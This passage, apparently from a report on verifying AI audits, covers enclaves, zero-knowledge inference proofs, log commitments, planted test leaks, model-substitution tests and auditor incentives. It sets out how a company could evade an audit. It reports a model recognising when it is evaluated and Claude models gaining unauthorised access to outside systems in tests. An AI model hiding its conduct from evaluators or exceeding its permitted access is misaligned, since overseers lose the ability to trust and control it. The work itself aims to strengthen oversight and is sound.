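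A seal reveals a physical attack but doesn't undo it. If ACME opened the case in March and extracted a key, the auditor might not find the broken seal until June, after a dozen weekly reports. The auditor would also have to seal the machine before ACME was first alone with it, because a key copied earlier would still work. Visits to seal and inspect the machine bring back some of the cost that continuous auditing was meant to save. They can be less frequent than traditional audits, though, because the inspector has to examine only one machine, not the whole system.

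#### Patching and revocation

Chip makers can fix some weaknesses after a sale. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process in which Intel publishes updated components and attestation shows whether a machine has them. An auditor can reject results from machines that lack the update. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a flaw that required physical access to exploit, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* states that such attacks fall outside AMD's threat model.

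Honest companies may fail the check for a while after Intel introduces a new security level, because Intel's attestation service applies it immediately and cloud providers need time to update all their machines. The certification body therefore needs a rule for this period, such as accepting results from machines without the update for two weeks but marking them as provisional.

A manufacturer can also revoke the certificate of a compromised chip. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation list so that verifiers would reject statements from a bot connected with published research. The change only worked for auditors who downloaded the new list. A sample checking tool that came with the bot used an old copy, so it would have kept accepting the statements.

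Revocation works well against attackers who publish their results. But a company that has secretly extracted a key has a strong incentive not to tell the manufacturer, and statements signed with that key look normal. The auditor should at least record which chip signed each result, so that it can re-examine old certificates if a chip's key is later revoked.

Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from different makers. If the auditor requires the results to agree, ACME has to break both technologies to falsify its leak rate. But this weakens confidentiality, because breaking either one exposes the weights and the test data.

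### Proofs that trust no machine

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The company could run its model on any computer and send the auditor a proof along with the answers. The auditor checks the proof on its own computer, so it doesn't matter who owns the hardware that produced it.

The company first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes the weights without disclosing them. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proof system for commercial AI services, the provider makes this commitment when it publishes the model, before any proof's random challenges. The company then proves that the model with these weights gave a particular answer to a particular prompt. For a leak test, it would also have to prove that the approved scanner correctly counted the leaks in the model's answers.

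Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the computation. Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, and an old trick shows how to check a product without recalculating it. Suppose ACME claims that

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     A × B = C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |                 | 43  50 |
```

The auditor picks a random vector, say r = (1, 10). It calculates B × r = (65, 87), then A × (65, 87) = (239, 543). C × r also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If ACME had written 21 instead of 22, C × r would have begun with 229.

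Checking the product of two n-by-n matrices this way takes on the order of n² operations, instead of the n³ needed to recompute it by the schoolbook method. A false product passes only if r happens to cancel the error, which is extremely unlikely when the auditor draws r from a huge range of numbers. Modern proof systems extend the idea to the whole model. Many use sumcheck, which reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about one random point. To keep the weights secret, these systems mask the values in the proof with random numbers.

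#### Proving times

Proving the computation takes much more work than checking the proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the 2024 system zkLLM on a Llama 2 model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for the much older GPT-2 models on a 32-thread processor. *Sable* (2026), a system for GPUs, reports its speed per parameter and token, which works out to 15 to 24 milliseconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters.

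| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 104 s for 16 tokens |
| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 s for 16 tokens |
| zkLLM | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 s for one inference |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 0.015–0.024 s per token |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the hardware and the statements being proved differ. *Sable* needed 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, partly because its GPU had 3.5 times as many cores. *Sable* also isn't zero-knowledge yet, so a proof might reveal information about the weights. FlashProve, the predecessor of *FlashProve-Next*, does hide the weights. According to *Sable*, FlashProve reaches a similar speed (0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter and token) on a model that uses only some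 of its parameters for each token.

If proving time grows in proportion to the number of tokens, *Sable* would take between 8.5 and 13.5 hours on one GPU to prove the 2 million tokens of the chatbot's leak test. At zkLLM's speed, a model of the same size would need about 22 days. The computing time for proofs of a weekly test on a medium-sized model has therefore become practical. The largest commercial models, and the billions of tokens that a busy service handles, still require much more computation.

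#### Proving only a sample

A company can save more time by committing to the whole computation and proving only the parts the auditor picks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* does this with a Merkle tree over the model's intermediate values. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds to check zkLLM's proof. But the company must reveal the sampled values and weights, and the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes.

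*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers of the model and scaled to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, in a single run. Sampling suits an audit because a cheating company has to escape detection many times. Suppose a model has 80 layers and the auditor checks eight, chosen separately for each answer. A company that falsifies one layer for one answer has a 90% chance of going undetected. To reduce its reported leaks from 120 to 100 in 20,000 answers, which would just pass, it has to falsify 20 answers, and the auditor has an 88% chance of catching at least one.

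The company must not be able to predict or influence which layers are sampled. If the software derives the sample from the company's own commitment, the company can change something trivial and try again until the sample misses the falsified layer. The main experiments in *Seal, Then Sample* did not use a public source of randomness, though separate controls covered it. They also used test parameters that the researchers generated themselves. In proof systems of this type, anyone who keeps the secret behind the parameters can forge proofs, so an independent group would have to generate the parameters for a real audit.

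#### What the proof leaves open

A proof about the model's answers covers only the computation specified in the statement it proves. Some systems, such as zkLLM, replace parts of the model with approximations that are easier to prove, while *Sable* reproduces every rounding step of a reference version. If the company's live service does the arithmetic differently, a few answers may differ from the proved ones, which matters when 20 leaks decide the result.

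Proving how the company trained the model is a separate task. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token challenge on models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Such a proof wouldn't make the leak rate more reliable, but it could support a different claim, such as one about how a committed model was produced.

Someone also has to check that the equations in the proof match the program the auditor reviewed. This is harder than comparing two hashes because few auditors can read such equations. An error in the equations could allow false proofs. Like an enclave, a proof system calculates correctly from whatever logs ACME gives it, even if they are false.

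### Comparing the four options

| | Main cost | Who could see confidential data | What the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's own premises | Transferring logs and models, running the tests | The auditor | Its own staff and computers |
| Enclave at a neutral host | Rent, some transfer, 1–18% lower GPU throughput | Nobody new, unless the enclave fails | The chip's manufacturer and the host |
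| Enclave at the auditee | 1–18% lower GPU throughput, possibly inspections | Nobody new | The chip's manufacturer, and the auditee not to attack the hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | Hours of proving and specialist engineering | Nobody new, if the proof is zero-knowledge | The mathematics, the proof software and its parameters |

Measuring on the auditor's premises gives the auditor the most control, but outsiders have to trust the auditor completely. An enclave there wouldn't reassure the company much, because the auditor would have physical access to the weights. A neutral host solves the problem for both sides, which makes it the best choice for ACME. Many companies of its size already keep their logs with a cloud provider, so they would have to move little data.

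An enclave at ACME's site makes sense when the logs must stay in the building, but only if the certificate records this location and an inspector checks the machine. Proofs are most attractive when there is no neutral host, as with a cloud company that develops its own models. Such a company has the computing capacity for them, and its auditor would otherwise have to trust hardware in the company's data centre.

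## Checking that the inputs and the tested system are genuine

Suppose ACME runs the approved scanner in a flawless enclave, but deletes 81 of the 180 leaking records from the log before the scanner reads it. The scanner signs a rate of 0.497%, and all the auditor's checks succeed. The true rate is still 0.9%, and ACME keeps a certificate it should lose.

To rule this out, the auditor has to check that nobody has altered the records used in the measurement, that none are missing, and that they came from the system customers use. Each check needs its own evidence, because a log that hasn't been altered since ACME first hashed it may still have gaps, and a complete log may describe a system that no customer uses.

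### Fixing the log before drawing the sample

An auditor may want to read some records by hand, for example to look for leaks that the scanner missed. If ACME learns which records the auditor wants while it can still edit the log, it only has to clean up those. The two sides can prevent this by doing things in the right order:

1. At the end of the week, ACME sends the auditor a commitment, consisting of the number of records and the root hash of a Merkle tree over the full log.
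2. The auditor draws 100 record numbers at random.
3. ACME hands over those records, with the hashes that connect each one to the root.
4. The auditor checks each record against the root and counts any record that ACME can't produce as a leak.
5. The enclave computes the root of the log it scans, so the auditor can confirm that the scanner read the same log.

The random draw stops ACME from picking a favorable sample, or from drawing 30 samples and submitting the best. It also protects ACME, because a hand-picked sample can look designed to produce a particular result, as Godinot and colleagues point out.

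The commitment doesn't help if ACME removed records before making it. A sample of 100 from the doctored log would contain 0.5 leaks on average, and one from the true log would contain 0.9, so the auditor couldn't tell which log a sample came from.

#### Hiding the sample as well

For audits that put questions to a model, Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the sample from the company. The company answers a large set of questions and commits to all the answers. The auditor then fetches some of them by private information retrieval, a method of reading a database entry without revealing which one.

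In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted 1 for the answer it wants and an encrypted 0 for each of the others. The company's computer multiplies each encrypted number by the matching answer and adds the results, without decrypting anything. If the answers are 1, 0, 1 and the auditor wants the third, the sum is 0×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 1. Only the auditor can decrypt this sum. One retrieval from a gigabyte of answers took about 0.12 seconds.

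In the earlier example of a 400-query fairness audit, the company could pass by changing two answers. If the auditor hides those 400 queries in a set of 2,000, the paper's formula gives 220 changes for a 95% chance of passing. This overstates the obstacle, because the formula gives a sufficient number of changes, not the minimum. Ten changes would bring the full set down to the limit and give the company roughly an even chance of passing.

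Godinot and colleagues also applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets, assuming that the auditor knew the correct answers to a few of the questions. Hiding the sample often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company. On the dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the records, that chance stayed very small even with 50 known answers.

The company still knows that all 2,000 questions belong to an audit, so it can have a safer model answer the whole set, even though it can't favour the 400 that count.

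### Comparing the log with copies held elsewhere

The auditor needs information from outside ACME to find records that ACME deleted before its commitment. Replies to customers may pass through an email provider or another company's gateway, and the customers receive them.

The simplest outside evidence is a count. If the gateway counted 20,000 outputs in a week and ACME committed to 19,919, the auditor knows that 81 are missing without seeing any customer's data. But if ACME only blanks out personal data, the counts match and the auditor has to compare the contents.

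Suppose the auditor holds independent copies of 100 random records from the week. ACME removed 81 of 20,000 records, so each copy has a 0.405% chance of matching a missing one. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 81/20,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

The auditor would find nothing wrong two times out of three. It would need to check about 725 copies for a 95% chance of discovering the cheating. Repeated checks would also work. If ACME cheats every week and the auditor checks 100 new copies each time, the chance of discovery passes 95% in the eighth week.

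The odds are poor because nearly all the copies are of harmless records, which ACME has no reason to remove. Copies of leaks are much more useful because ACME deleted 45% of its leaks. If a few customers forwarded replies containing a stranger's phone number, the auditor could learn more from those than from hundreds of random records. Setting up an address for such complaints would cost the auditor almost nothing.

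The gateway can send the auditor a hash of each selected reply instead of the reply itself, mixing in a random value so that nobody can guess the contents. This works only if both sides hash the same bytes, so a logger that strips the footer from every reply would make unaltered records look altered. ACME must also have no administrator rights over the gateway, or it could delete the copies too.

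### Planting leaks

The auditor can also create leaks itself and check whether they reach the log. With ACME's agreement in the audit contract to secret tests, the procedure could be:

1. The auditor opens customer accounts under invented names, each with an invented phone number and address.
2. Writing as one invented customer, it sends tickets that tempt the assistant to reveal another's details.
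3. When a reply contains the other customer's phone number, the auditor keeps it as proof of a leak. No real person's data is involved.
4. ACME commits to the week's log.
5. The auditor requests the records of those tickets. It checks that they are present and unaltered, and that the scanner counted them.

If ACME treats the planted leaks like the real ones, each has a 55% chance of surviving the deletion of 81 out of 180 leaks. The chance that all five planted leaks survive is 0.55⁵, or about 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of discovering that something is missing. This makes five planted leaks about as effective as 725 random copies. They also test the scanner. If it misses 45% of leaks, it has the same 95% chance of missing at least one of the five.

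If the assistant leaks on 0.9% of ordinary tickets, the auditor would have to send about 556 tickets to get five leaks on average. Tickets more likely to cause a leak would reduce that number but might attract attention.

The auditor must leave the planted leaks out of the final rate. An honest company with 98 leaks in 20,000 records has a rate of 0.49% and passes. Counting five planted leaks would make it 103 in 20,005, or 0.51%, and the auditor would have caused the company to fail.

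#### If ACME recognises the planted cases

Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance of detection when the company may recognise some of the planted cases:

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here k is the number of planted cases and m/n is the share of cases that the company alters. The letter q stands for the chance that a planted case looks like any other to the company. With five planted leaks and 45% of leaks removed, the results are:

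| Chance that a planted leak goes unrecognised (q) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 0% | 0% |

In the last row, ACME keeps all five planted leaks and deletes 81 others. The test is then worse than no test, because the auditor finds everything it planted and may conclude that the log is complete.

ACME might notice that several new customers have never bought anything, or that their tickets all come from one office's network. Even without identifying the auditor's new accounts, ACME could leave their records intact by using a script that deletes only leaks involving customers who joined more than a year ago. The auditor therefore needs accounts with a believable history, and has to replace them once ACME discovers them. It can delay discovery by requesting the planted records along with several hundred others.

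The need for secrecy is general. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study auditors who compare a platform's answers with correct answers from the auditors' own data. They prove that this comparison is useless if the platform knows what the auditor will accept as honest, because the platform can then send a set of answers that is fair and that the auditor will accept.

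Private data helps more on some tasks than on others. In experiments with US employment data and celebrity photographs, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the task was to recognise whether someone was smiling, the amount they could hide fell towards zero as the number of samples grew. In the other cases, they could still hide some unfairness with 5,000 samples. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so a platform can pass off altered answers as ordinary errors.

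ACME's log also has ordinary errors. If the auditor accepts that a full disk may lose up to 1% of records, the 81 deletions (0.4%) fall within the allowance. To tell deliberate deletion from accidental loss, the auditor can compare the planted leaks with the harmless test tickets. A full disk would drop both at the same rate, so if two of the five planted leaks are missing and all 551 harmless test tickets are there, an accident is a poor explanation. At a random loss of 0.4%, two or more of five particular records would disappear about once in 6,000 weeks.

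### Integrity and coverage

Even an honest log may cover less than its readers assume. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish a record's integrity (who could have altered it) from its coverage (what it is about). Certisyn, a verification provider, excluded 82 web addresses because its readings of them may have been partial. This was a coverage problem, which no signature or enclave could have fixed. Certisyn's Joel Hillier published the measurements in October 2026, and a revised version of Ghanem and Al-Bander's September paper draws on them.

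Hillier also found that, of 298 pages whose hash had changed at a later observation, 294 had exactly as many bytes as before. A check that compared only lengths would have missed all 294. ACME could exploit such a check by replacing every digit of the leaked phone numbers with an X, which would leave the record count and file size unchanged. Comparing hashes would reveal the edit if someone outside ACME had a hash of the original.

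To deal with coverage, Ghanem and Al-Bander adopt a device that Hillier proposed, a declaration of scope with three fields. For ACME's log it might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Did the observation finish? | Yes, except for 14 replies that the logger cut off at its size limit |
| What population does it cover? | All outputs and log entries of the ticket assistant, 6–12 July 2026 |
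| What does it exclude, and why? | 6 records deleted at customers' request; 120 tickets from ACME's own test account |

A record without this declaration may support conclusions only about the part the software observed. The audit report must also state what share of the important records have the declaration. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration separate from their grades for tampering, because someone can forge a complete record and an enclave can attest a record that leaves things out.

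ACME would write the declaration itself, and could leave out an exclusion as easily as a leak. But if a company declares full coverage and then can't produce a planted ticket, the auditor can prove that the declaration was false. The declaration also discloses honest gaps. For example, an auditor who reads that the logger cut off 14 replies can ask what was in them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want auditors to publish their own error rates. An auditor that has measured how much its checks detect should also report how often they raise false alarms, because a check that flagged every log would detect all cheating. Certisyn tested its instrument on 60 clean cases and got no false alarms, which is encouraging but consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

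### When customers use a different system

A complete and genuine log can still describe the wrong system. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as serving another model under the advertised name, whether deliberately or not. The substitute may be a smaller model, a compressed or fine-tuned version of the advertised one, or a model from a different family.

Even partial substitution can push a system over a limit. Suppose the chatbot company tests a model that leaks on 0.3% of prompts, but at busy times sends 10% of customers' requests to a cheaper model that leaks on 3%. The certificate is based on the 0.3% rate, but the leak rate for customers at those times is 0.57%.

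#### What the theory rules out

Research on this problem began with small models that make yes-or-no decisions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered a platform that shows the auditor one model, then deploys another that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. They calculated how far the difference in treatment between two groups could change without the auditor noticing.

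That difference can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points, a range of 200. If the platform's models can fit any pattern of answers, an auditor who checks a share f of each group narrows the range to 200 × (1 − f) points. Checking 10% of each group leaves 180 points, and checking 90% leaves 20. With models this flexible, the auditor can't infer one person's answer from another's, so the range doesn't depend on which people the auditor picks, and no selection method beats random sampling.

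Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues then tested linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision tree on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 records, with 500 combinations of settings. They measured a model's flexibility by how well it could fit random labels. The more flexible a model was, the more the platform could change it after an audit of 10% of the records.

On the two larger datasets, the settings that gave the best accuracy were easy to audit, so an honest platform would cause few problems. But a platform that wanted to evade the audit could choose flexible settings and usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. The exceptions were linear models and single decision trees on the smallest dataset.

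The same argument applies to chatbots, though these figures don't. A large language model can learn to answer a fixed list of 20,000 prompts safely and still leak in response to others, so the company wouldn't have to falsify anything during the audit.

Later work, including calculations by Verma and colleagues, has added detail but has not solved the problem. Private reference data and hidden samples make it harder for a platform to alter its answers during an audit, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge that the platform can still change its model after a one-time audit. The auditor therefore has to keep testing the live service.

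#### Recognising a substitute from its answers

Several recent tests use only the output text to check whether it came from the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that sends each prompt only once and works with natural questions, so the provider can't easily distinguish the audit from ordinary traffic. The paper also cites earlier findings that providers can evade such audits by substituting another model at random or by treating known benchmark questions differently.

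*API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect partial substitution. The main difficulty is that honest providers run the same model in different ways, so unusual text doesn't prove that a provider has substituted another model. The test looks for individual answers that would be unlikely from the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how random its text is.

The evaluation used 143,955 responses, including responses from 26 honest services that ran one of two open models. An audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and two to eight minutes of computing on a GPU. According to *API-TAIL*, if a provider uses another model for 10% of answers, competing tests that accept the same range of honest set-ups have no power to detect the substitution with 200 requests.

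*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that checks based only on output behaviour or style often do poorly at detecting realistic model substitution. It also notes that outside auditors typically see a fixed user interface and can't control the model's settings or the provider's logs.

In a certification scheme, the auditor could have better access than that. If an enclave already holds the audited model for the leak test, it can also calculate how likely that model was to write each live answer, without showing the auditor the weights. This test would still be worse at detecting a change that barely affects the wording, such as a looser filter for personal data.

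### Attaching proof to each answer

A service can also accompany every answer with evidence of where it came from. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) do this for guardrails, programs that check an AI agent's actions or replies and block unsafe ones. Users normally have only the developer's word that a guardrail is running.

The developer puts a public guardrail and a small program that controls the agent's inputs and outputs into an enclave, and the processor hashes them. The private agent loads afterwards, so its instructions stay secret. Each reply can carry a signed statement containing two hashes, one of the public code and one of the user's message and the reply. The user compares the first hash with the published code and the second with the conversation.

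Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks on their prototype, changing a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100. The check caught every change. Running in the enclave made guardrails and replies 25 to 38% slower. Signing a statement took another tenth of a second, and the rented machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

The proof shows that the guardrail ran, but not that it worked. In the experiments, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe material. A leak filter with the same success rate would cut ACME's leak rate from 0.9% to about 0.41%, which would pass, but the auditor would have to measure the reduction separately. The developer can also study the public guardrail and search for harmful replies that it lets through.

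The proof also doesn't cover most of the agent. The processor doesn't hash the private part, so a flaw in the public program might let the agent run commands in the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only written instructions in the private part, not executable code. Their prototype also sent its requests to an outside language model. The public code shows which service it calls, but the user has to trust that service to run the model it advertises.

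#### A draft standard for receipts

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July 2026, proposes a standard signed receipt for a single request to an AI model. Each receipt contains hashes of the model files, the request, the response and the enclave's attestation statement. The draft is a work in progress and expires on 6 January 2027.

The draft is unusually clear about what a signature on these fields is worth. It sorts them by whether anyone besides the service can confirm them:

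| Field | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and response | Anyone who has the original messages |
| Hash of the model | Anyone who has the approved model's hash |
| Random number against replay | Only the party that supplied it |
| Measurements of the enclave's code | Anyone who obtains and checks the processor's own statement |
| Time, sequence number, "production" or "evaluation" mode | Nobody, because the service simply asserts them |

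Even the fields that others can confirm leave important gaps. A matching model hash identifies a set of files but doesn't prove that the service loaded them. The hashes of the request and response don't prove that the model produced that response to that request. To close these gaps, someone has to review the program that signs the receipts and check that the enclave runs it. The attestation in this version also covers only the main processor, while large models run mostly on GPUs.

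Receipts can't show that the log is complete either. A gap in the sequence numbers may mean that a receipt is missing, but the numbering starts again whenever the service restarts, and a compromised service could write any number. ACME could also route some customers to a server that issues no receipts.

Tsyrulnikov mentions several remedies outside the receipt. The most useful for an audit is to have the customer's software require proof that the receipt is in a public log. If ACME's app displayed replies only with this proof, ACME couldn't serve a customer without logging the reply. This wouldn't work for replies sent by ordinary email.

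### Volkswagen and the road test

Hashes and receipts cannot expose a system that detects when it is being tested and changes its behaviour, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years. The official laboratory test accurately measured nitrogen oxides while a car ran on rollers. But the engine software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect the test, and ran the emission controls at full strength only during the test.

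Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens that had met the US limit in the laboratory but emitted roughly 5 to 35 times that limit on the road. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. In September 2015 it admitted that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

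An AI model might learn to tell tests from normal use without anyone programming it to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reported increased signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

The auditor can run the equivalent of a road test by sending prompts to the chatbot from ordinary customer accounts and comparing the leak rate with the official result. An enclave that holds the customer records can identify the real leaks, as in the official test. The engineers needed only three cars because the difference was so large, but a leak rate of 0.9% is much harder to tell from one of 0.4%. With 3,000 secret prompts, the auditor would expect 27 leaks at 0.9% and 12 at 0.4%. If it flagged the company at 19 or more leaks, it would wrongly accuse an honest company about 4% of the time and miss a dishonest one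 about as often.

The secret prompts should cover the same subjects as the official ones, or a difference in leak rates might only reflect a difference in difficulty. They also need new wording and irregular timing. A chatbot that recognises the official test will also recognise a secret test that copies its prompts word for word.

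## What still rests on the auditor's word

Suppose that ACME's log is complete, the enclave ran the approved scanner, and secret prompts confirm that customers use the certified system. ACME's customers still have to take the auditor's word on six points:

| The auditor vouches that | How this can be false although every check succeeds |
|---|---|
| The scope is suitable | The certificate covers the ticket assistant, but most leaks come from a phone assistant outside the scope |
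| The metric measures the risk | A reply that exposes 5,000 customers counts as one leak |
| A competent reviewer read the code | The reviewer overlooked a missing phone-number format |
| The approved hash belongs to that code | ACME built the package from different source code |
| Nobody else can use the auditor's signing key | A thief has approved a scanner that nobody reviewed |
| The auditor reports every failure | The auditor let ACME repeat a bad week and reported only the pass |

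Anyone with the right files can check whether a hash matches a program. The choice of scope and metric is harder to check, because experts can honestly disagree about it and a precise number can still measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of refusal rates, which show how often a model declines a request. A model that refused every question about suicide could score well but would never direct anyone in a crisis to help.

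Detecting a failure is also useless if nobody acts on it. The Trusted Computing Group points out that attestation does nothing for security when the checking software only logs the results where nobody looks.

### A valid signature on a misleading number

Suppose the auditor tests ACME's scanner on 200 sample replies, each containing a phone number or address in a domestic format. The scanner finds 198 of them. The auditor records a detection rate of 99%, approves the scanner and signs its hash.

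That week's log contains 180 leaks, 100 in domestic formats and 80 in foreign ones, for a true rate of 0.9%. The scanner finds 99 of the domestic leaks and none of the foreign ones, so the enclave signs a rate of 99 in 20,000, or 0.495%, and ACME passes.

Nobody has cheated, and every check passes. The hash matches, the log is genuine, and the signature correctly shows that the approved scanner counted 99 leaks. Sealing the scanner also keeps the fault in place, because ACME can't add the missing formats without a new review. Planted leaks could expose the gap, but the same auditor would write them, and a team that forgot foreign phone numbers in its review will probably forget them again.

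Anthropic made a mistake of this kind in 2026 when it searched its records for security incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic's Claude models might have had internet access. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but it relied on a search by AI agents that missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident among them.

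Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is useful evidence, but four cases are a small test. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

### Certifiers who did not test enough

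Auditors have also approved products and accounts without doing the work their approval implied. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said the company had deceived it, but a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021.

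In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the rules in force at the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine the company's business records. They had to act only if there were signs that something was wrong. A certifier could therefore follow the legal procedure and read the manufacturer's documents without ever testing the silicone. The EU's newer medical device rules require unannounced audits at least once every five years.

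A 2024 US case involved much less testing than that. The Securities and Exchange Commission charged the audit firm BF Borgers with failures that affected more than 1,500 company filings. According to the Commission, staff copied the previous period's audit papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties, and the Commission barred them from auditing companies it regulates.

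The partly disputed allegations against the compliance start-up Delve concern security certification, a field closer to ACME's. An enclave would have made Borgers' copied papers harder to pass off as new, because each measurement would need a fresh signature. An enclave couldn't have helped in the implant case unless someone had decided to measure the silicone.

### Letting others check the work

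Publishing the scanner's code and hash is the easiest way to reduce dependence on the auditor's competence. Anyone could then give the program a reply containing a foreign phone number and see it fail. ACME might object that the code reveals how its logs work. The auditor should also publish its test examples, at least after replacing them with new ones, because a 99% detection rate means little to readers who can't see what the scanner was tested on.

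With a reproducible build, anyone who has the source code can repeat the build and check that the code matches the hash, so it no longer matters whether the auditor built the package itself. Making a build reproducible mostly takes engineering time. It doesn't improve the code, so ACME's weak scanner would still miss 81 leaks.

A public log of approvals would show which hash each auditor approved and when, so an auditor couldn't secretly approve a more lenient version for one client or backdate an approval. The log would also reveal the use of a stolen signing key, if the auditor watches for approvals it didn't make. Storing the hashes costs very little.

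Such a log also needs to include refusals. If each auditor has a 20% chance of overlooking the scanner's fault, a company that tries four auditors has a 59% chance of getting at least one approval. A log of approvals alone would leave out the auditors who refused. Auditors could prevent this by registering each engagement before they start the review. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

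#### A second auditor

A second auditor helps most if it makes different mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a standard formula for the chance that two reviewers both miss a fault:

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that each reviewer misses the fault, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If p is 10%, two reviewers both miss the fault 1% of the time when their misses are unrelated, and 10% of the time when their misses are identical, which is no better than using one reviewer.

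To get a realistic value for ρ, Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment with nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges' errors overlapped so much that the panel was only about as informative as two independent judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. At that value, two reviewers would both miss a fault about 5% of the time. The judges were rating generated text, and Ghanem and Al-Bander treat the result as only indicative for audits. The errors of human auditors who follow the same checklist may overlap more or less.

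A full second audit could double the cost. In ACME's case, another firm would only need to test the scanner with its own examples, without seeing the first auditor's. Ten replies with foreign phone numbers would have exposed the fault.

### Changing whom the auditor answers to

An accreditation body examines whether a certifier meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and can withdraw its accreditation. One requirement is that the person who makes the certification decision must not have carried out the evaluation. Accreditation makes gross incompetence less likely, but small audit firms may struggle with the fees and paperwork.

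ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for developing and using AI. A company can have sound procedures and still have a chatbot that leaks, so such a certificate wouldn't establish the leak rate. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the standard covers an auditor's impartiality but not the protection of the evidence or the technology the auditor shares with the company being audited.

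Brundage and colleagues want a more specialised scheme, with tiers of accreditation for auditors of frontier AI. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. It would be especially useful for checking whether auditors report failures, because it could inspect their files.

#### Who pays

An auditor whose client can replace it next year has a reason to approve a doubtful scanner. The certification body could remove much of that pressure by collecting a fee from every company and assigning auditors at random. Companies could then no longer choose a specialist, and a new auditor would need time to learn each client's system.

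Good evidence for this comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. In the experimental group, the organisers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't, and their factories reduced pollution.

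The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. It is still the strongest reason to prefer random assignment over rules that only require auditors to disclose who pays them. Auditors in Gujarat also often reported readings just below the legal limit, and a leak rate of 0.495% against a limit of 0.5% would fit that pattern.

#### A regulator's right to repeat the test

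A regulator with access to the logs could do its own measurement of the leak rate. It would have to use its own scanner, because running the approved one again would find the same 99 leaks. It would also have to act before ACME deletes the evidence after 180 days.

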